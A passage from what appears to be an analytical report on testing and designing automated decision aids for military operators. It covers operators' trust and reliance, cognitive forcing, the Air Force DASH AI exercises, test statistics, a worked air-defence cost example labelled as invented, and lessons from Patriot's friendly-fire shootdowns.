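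The displayed confidence percentages may have been part of the problem. The aid's true accuracy varied by about 40 points between easy and difficult problems, but the displayed confidence varied by at most 15. A student who saw "78 percent" could not have known that recommendations with such a score were never wrong. The experiment therefore tested a compressed confidence scale, and an accurate one might have worked better.

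### Four influences on dependence

Both groups of students followed the aid less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people need more help when a problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues did find that people sorting shapes sought more help from automation, and were more influenced by it, when the task was difficult.

To explain such differences, Pharmer and colleagues use a model that Wickens, Sargent and Walters published in 2024. It names four influences on how much people depend on an aid:

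- **Reliability.** People depend more on a more reliable aid, though often by less than its reliability warrants.
- **Task difficulty.** A hard problem makes people less sure of their own answer, which increases dependence. It also causes the aid to make more errors, which can reduce trust and dependence if people notice them.
- **Transparency.** People generally depend more on an aid when they can understand what it is doing and why.
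- **Degree of automation.** An aid can diagnose the situation only, or also advise what to do about it.

In the navigation task, students saw a score after every trial, so they could learn that the aid often failed on difficult problems. The second effect of difficulty seems to have outweighed the first. Students followed even correct advice less often on difficult problems than on moderate ones, which reduced safety because the aid was usually right.

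The model treats dependence on an aid as separate from trust in it. In the two navigation experiments, the correlation between students' trust in the aid and how often they followed it ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for between a fifth and just under half of the variation in how often they followed it. In the hostile-ship experiment, the explanation raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale without significantly changing how often people followed the aid. A designer who tests only whether an explanation increases operators' trust could easily approve one that has no effect on their decisions.

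The model lists the influences but not their sizes, so a designer can use it to decide what to measure and would still need to measure it.

The first navigation experiment suggests a form of transparency that takes no time during the task. Before they began, 72 students learned that the aid took into account the rules for avoiding collisions, which favour turning right. In an earlier version, where the aid ignored the rules, students followed only 48 percent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 61 percent in the new version. Students in the new version also followed wrong advice less often, 68 percent of the time instead of 85 percent.

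That is the pattern a designer would want, but the evidence for it is weak. The two groups came from separate studies, and both the aid and the instructions had changed. Students may have followed the new aid more because its advice was more sensible. Pharmer and colleagues also say in their results that safety improved but in their discussion that it did not.

### Judging before seeing the advice

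The other additions show the recommendation from the start. With "cognitive forcing", operators have to commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, so it can't influence how they first read the evidence.

Its main value is that it shows where to check. Take a person who is right 83 percent of the time in a two-choice task and an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, and suppose that their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases:

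| | Cases | Person right | Aid right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 66.5 | 62.25 | 62.25 |
| They disagree | 33.5 | 20.75 | 12.75 |

The 33.5 disagreements include 20.75 of the aid's 25 errors, so a person who rechecks only those cases could catch most of those errors. If the person resolves 80 percent of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy rises to about 89 percent. Judging first doesn't help without this second look. Someone who always keeps their first answer is right 83 percent of the time, the same as without the aid, and someone who always switches to the aid's answer is right 75 percent of the time.

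People don't necessarily defend their first answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many students gave up correct first answers once the AI adviser argued against them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from Li and colleagues, in which an AI that gave explanations and guided people's reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Guided reflection is a related technique, but it doesn't necessarily require people to answer before they see the advice.

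The hostile-ship experiment used a milder version. The aid stayed silent until the sixth move, partly because it needed data and partly so that participants would collect their own evidence. They still agreed with it on 71 percent of the trials where it was wrong. Every participant had the same delay, so agreement might have been higher without it. Some of this agreement may not have been over-reliance. The participant and the aid watched the same movements, a quarter of which were random, so an innocent ship that happened to move suspiciously could have misled both, and judging first can't reveal an error that the operator and the aid share.

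Judging before seeing the recommendation requires a complete manual decision on every case. In the vehicle task, correct decisions took about 14 seconds in practice without the aid and 11 seconds with it, so judging first would add at least three seconds to each mission, plus the time for second looks. Workload might change less, since students rated the practice missions as no more demanding than the aided ones. However, they did the practice missions first, when they were fresh. In the ten-second targeting task, a first judgment could use all the available time, and the recommendation would then come too late to help.

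A possible compromise is to require operators to make a first judgment only when the context is poor or confidence is low. This would save time, but it would miss the errors that an aid makes with high confidence, which operators are least likely to catch.

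## Testing a form of support before it is used

An organisation can't apply accuracy figures from students choosing artillery units, or from pilots landing with ice on the tail, to a particular command post. Before adopting an aid, it has to measure its own operators doing their own job. Armed forces already run exercises that resemble such a test, but their published results leave out the comparisons needed to choose between information and recommendations.

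### Recent Air Force exercises

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week exercises in which software teams write AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat. The series is called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

In the first exercise, in April 2025, the tools recommended possible actions against a target. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing equipment, then similar scenarios with the new tools. Henley (2025) reports in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software made about as many errors as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain part of the improvement, but it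 is very unlikely to explain all of it.

The second exercise, in July 2025, involved choosing the best weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools produced ranked lists, often with reasons. Two of them each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Operators cannot check 300 options, so they depend on the ranking. The useful figure would be how often the first few entries were valid, but the published figures cover the recommendations as a whole. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that about 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

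According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. Operators are more likely to accept subtle errors than absurd ones, so it matters how often they accepted these.

Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third exercise, in September 2025, the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for plans that people made in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from the colonel in charge. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under stress. The operators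 also had unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, and the best tool's developers had cleaned and reformatted the whole briefing package for it.

In this report's terms, 97 percent is the reliability of an aid and 48 percent is a manual baseline. Neither measures how accurate an operator is when using the aid. The 97 percent is also the best result among seven teams, and the top score in a small contest is usually due partly to luck, so a buyer should expect a lower score on new problems.

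In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three jobs. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one captain said the team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier, but the team had also had a week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. Another DASH exercise, in July 2026, used tools that recommended actions against targets, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). It compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools, but Henley gives no accuracy figures in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

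None of these accounts reports how accurate operators were when a recommendation was wrong, or mentions a condition in which operators had organised information without a recommendation. The Air Force may have some of the missing data, since its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload in the second exercise. The published results show that the tools are fast and that some are often right, but they do not show that recommendations work better than information.

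### Estimating reliability for each kind of case

Testers can measure an aid's reliability without operators by running the software on thousands of recorded or simulated cases and comparing its output with the correct answers. The cases have to resemble those the aid will handle in use, and Patriot illustrates the risk of testing with cases that don't.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic behind Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where air traffic is crowded and ambiguous. Early studies found the logic too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual cases) for ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements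 destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

By that count, Patriot was right 82 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent accuracy of the aid in the targeting experiment. The figure would be much higher if every track counted as a case, including all the aircraft Patriot correctly left alone. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third error that neither count includes, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. With only 11 engagements, two errors are statistically compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent, so a combat record can't replace a test.

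Testers should therefore estimate reliability separately for each kind of case. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of image software that was trained on exposed targets in summer and makes mistakes on partly hidden ones in winter. An overall average can conceal this weakness. Suppose an aid is right about 95 percent of ordinary aircraft and 60 percent of friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed. If the second group makes up 2 percent of traffic, overall reliability is still 94.3 percent.

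Testers need to collect rare cases deliberately. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*, so they need 300 flawless cases to show that the rate is under 1 percent. They can include far more rare cases than would occur naturally, then weight the results by how common each kind is. They also need a way to establish the correct answers without relying on the aid. Lowrance and colleagues point out that analysts can find targets the software missed only by checking the sensor data without its cues.

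### Setting up the comparison

The operators' part of the test needs three conditions: no aid, information automation and decision automation. The two aids should draw on the same data and contain the same underlying faults. If the recommender also makes ranking errors, testers should include them at their natural rate and report them separately.

The manual baseline should be as good as current practice allows, with familiar equipment and typical problems. There were reasons to use unfamiliar problems in the third DASH exercise, but an unusually hard baseline makes any aid look better.

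Three conditions can come in six orders. With 24 crews, four can follow each order, and testers should rotate the scenarios so that no set of scenarios is always paired with the same aid. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the conditions, which avoids the fixed-order problem of the 2012 targeting study. It doesn't prevent carry-over. For example, a crew that has just used a poor recommender may also distrust the information list. Testers can check for carry-over by analyzing only the first condition each crew used. If the result differs from the full analysis, they need a separate group of crews for each condition.

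Test deadlines and competing tasks should match those of the real job at its quietest and its busiest. The software should also stay fixed during the measured runs. In the DASH exercises, developers sat near the operators and changed the tools in response to their comments, which is a good way to build software but makes it hard to tell which version the results apply to. Operators who helped shape a tool shouldn't also test it.

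| What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct-advice trials, on wrong-advice trials and overall | Reporting only the overall figure |
| Decision time and missed deadlines | Averaging the times of correct decisions only, which leaves out people who never finished |
| Which data operators opened, and what they remember it showing | Treating a click as proof of verification |
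| The type and consequence of each error | Counting a second-best weapon the same as an attack on a friendly unit |

The manual baseline for wrong-advice trials should come from the same kinds of case, because cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### Why a more reliable aid is harder to test

In 100 trials, an 80 percent reliable aid gives wrong advice 20 times and a 95 percent reliable aid gives it five times. The better aid thus provides less evidence about what happens when it fails. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

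√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

for a person with true accuracy *p* over *n* trials. If *p* is 75 percent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 trials and 19 with five. Someone who is truly 75 percent accurate has a 24 percent chance of getting all five right and a 37 percent chance of getting three or fewer right. A single operator's score on five trials is close to useless.

Adding participants reduces the standard error of an average, which shrinks with the square root of their number. If 16 equally able people each see five wrong recommendations, the standard error for the group is about 5 percentage points. Finding a difference between two forms of support takes more people. The last column of the next table gives the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points. The numbers are based on the assumptions that each person does 100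 trials with each form and is right on about 75 percent of wrong-advice trials, and that the effect of the form varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Reliability | Wrong-advice trials per person, each form | One person's standard error | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 10 points | 23 |
| 95% | 5 | 19 points | 67 |
| 99% | 1 | 43 points | about 300 |

Few armies could spare 300 trained operators for one test. Testing many operators also helps little if they all see the same five faults, because the aid will produce others that the test didn't cover, so different crews should see different faults. Even a precise average is a poor guide to how any one operator will do, as in the 2012 study, where the two groups differed only when the advice was wrong.

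Adding errors to an aid as a shortcut in testing would change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. If an aid that will be right 95 percent of the time in use is right only 80 percent of the time in the test, operators would notice the errors and rely on it less. In the earlier model of random checking, the added errors would make operators look three times as good at catching errors as they really were. Removing the added errors later wouldn't quickly restore operators' reliance on the aid, since trust recovers slowly after failures, according to research that Hawley and colleagues cite.

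Some slower methods don't change the aid's error rate. One is to run the test over several shifts, so that 400 trials with a 95 percent reliable aid include 20 trials with wrong advice. Another is to give each person a long, realistic run of correct advice and then a single failure, as the space-capsule experiment did. With 100 people, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. This second method measures the response to a first failure well, but not how people behave after several.

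### An air-defence choice worked through

Suppose a missile battery protects an airfield, and its crew must decide whether to engage each approaching aircraft. One proposed display shows speed, height, course, identification signals and distance from the approved flight corridors. A second uses the same data to recommend "engage" or "hold". Both are correct for 90 percent of recorded tracks, and all their errors come from faulty data. Crews test both displays in quiet conditions, with 60 seconds per aircraft, and in a simulated raid, with 15 seconds.

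These are the invented results, as percentages of the decisions in each row:

| Support | Quiet: late or missed engagement | Quiet: friendly aircraft engaged | Raid: late or missed engagement | Raid: friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 12 | 1 | 45 | 2 |
| Information, when correct | 7 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Information, when wrong | 20 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Recommendation, when correct | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
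| Recommendation, when wrong | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |

The commander judges that engaging a friendly aircraft is ten times as serious as a late or missed engagement. For the recommendation in a raid, late and missed engagements come to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5 per 100 decisions, and friendly aircraft engaged come to 0.1 × 20, or 2. The total cost is 7.5 + 10 × 2 = 27.5. The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

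| Condition | Overall accuracy | Late or missed, per 100 | Friendly engaged, per 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no aid | 87.0% | 12.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
| Quiet, information | 91.2% | 8.3 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| Quiet, recommendation | 93.3% | 5.2 | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| Raid, no aid | 53.0% | 45.0 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| Raid, information | 68.4% | 31.0 | 0.6 | 37.0 |
| Raid, recommendation | 90.5% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 27.5 |

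In quiet conditions the recommendation gives more correct decisions, but the information display is the better choice because it leads to a third as many attacks on friendly aircraft. In a raid the crew doesn't have time to work through the information, and the recommendation prevents enough late engagements to outweigh the extra risk to friendly aircraft. The choice depends heavily on how the commander weighs these errors. In quiet conditions the recommendation would be better only if attacking a friendly aircraft were less than about three times as serious as a late or missed engagement. In a raid it stays better until such an attack is about 17 times as serious.

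The measurements also have to be precise enough to support the choice. In a raid, the information display is the better choice when the aid's reliability is below 84 percent. An estimate of 90 percent from 200 tracks has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to exclude 84 percent. With only 50 tracks the margin is about 8 points, so the true reliability could still be below 84 percent.

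Applying the break-even formula to costs shows what to do if reliability changes after the aid enters service, for example because an enemy starts jamming the radar:

| Reliability | Cheapest in quiet conditions | Cheapest in a raid |
|---|---|---|
| Above 96% | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| 84–96% | Information | Recommendation |
| 76–84% | Information | Information |
| 50–76% | No aid | Information |
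| Below 50% | No aid | No aid |

This assumes that crews respond to correct and wrong advice as they did in the test. That's reasonable for a while after an unnoticed change, because they have no reason to act differently. Later they may check the advice more or stop using the aid, and the battery would need to be run again.

Noticing the change requires records of the aid's errors, so someone has to establish what each aircraft really was. This is easier in exercises than in war. If a review of 100 recent cases finds 16 or more errors, the battery could treat the aid as having deteriorated. A 90 percent reliable aid would make that many errors by chance about 4 percent of the time, while an aid whose reliability had fallen to 80 percent would do so 87 percent of the time.

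### What Patriot crews faced outside the laboratory

A crew that follows the table above would switch displays when a raid begins, and switching can cause an accident. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not engage until somebody made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries under its command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

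The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Testing one person at one screen could not have exposed this problem. A test needs to include the whole crew, the headquarters above it, spoken orders and mode changes, especially where a procedure is meant to make the aid safer.

Laboratory participants also make a decision every few seconds or minutes. An Army general asked Hawley's organisation how crews could be vigilant after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens, according to research cited by Hawley and colleagues. At least part of a test should therefore be a long, dull watch with one or two important events at unpredictable times.

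In many experiments, the evidence against a wrong recommendation is on the screen. The battery that fired on the Tornado lacked such evidence. The Tornado's identification system had failed, and the American troops lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft, according to a British ministerial report quoted by The Register (2004). SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel found that Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors and had too much autonomy. Testers should give operators only the evidence they will have in the field and include trials in which some of it is missing.

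Manual skill can also fade once an aid is in service. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Such a loss would undermine the "no aid" entries in the table, which hold only if the crew can still do as well alone as it did during the test. The battery would need to repeat the manual baseline regularly and train crews to maintain it. Hawley and colleagues also note that users take time to discover how a new system really works, so the first results from the field should count as part of the test.

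A known fault may still go uncorrected. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the advisory panel called the problem behind the Patriot shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode more than ten years before the shootdowns. An organisation can make such a warning harder to ignore by deciding before the test which results would rule out recommendations and who has the authority to turn them off.
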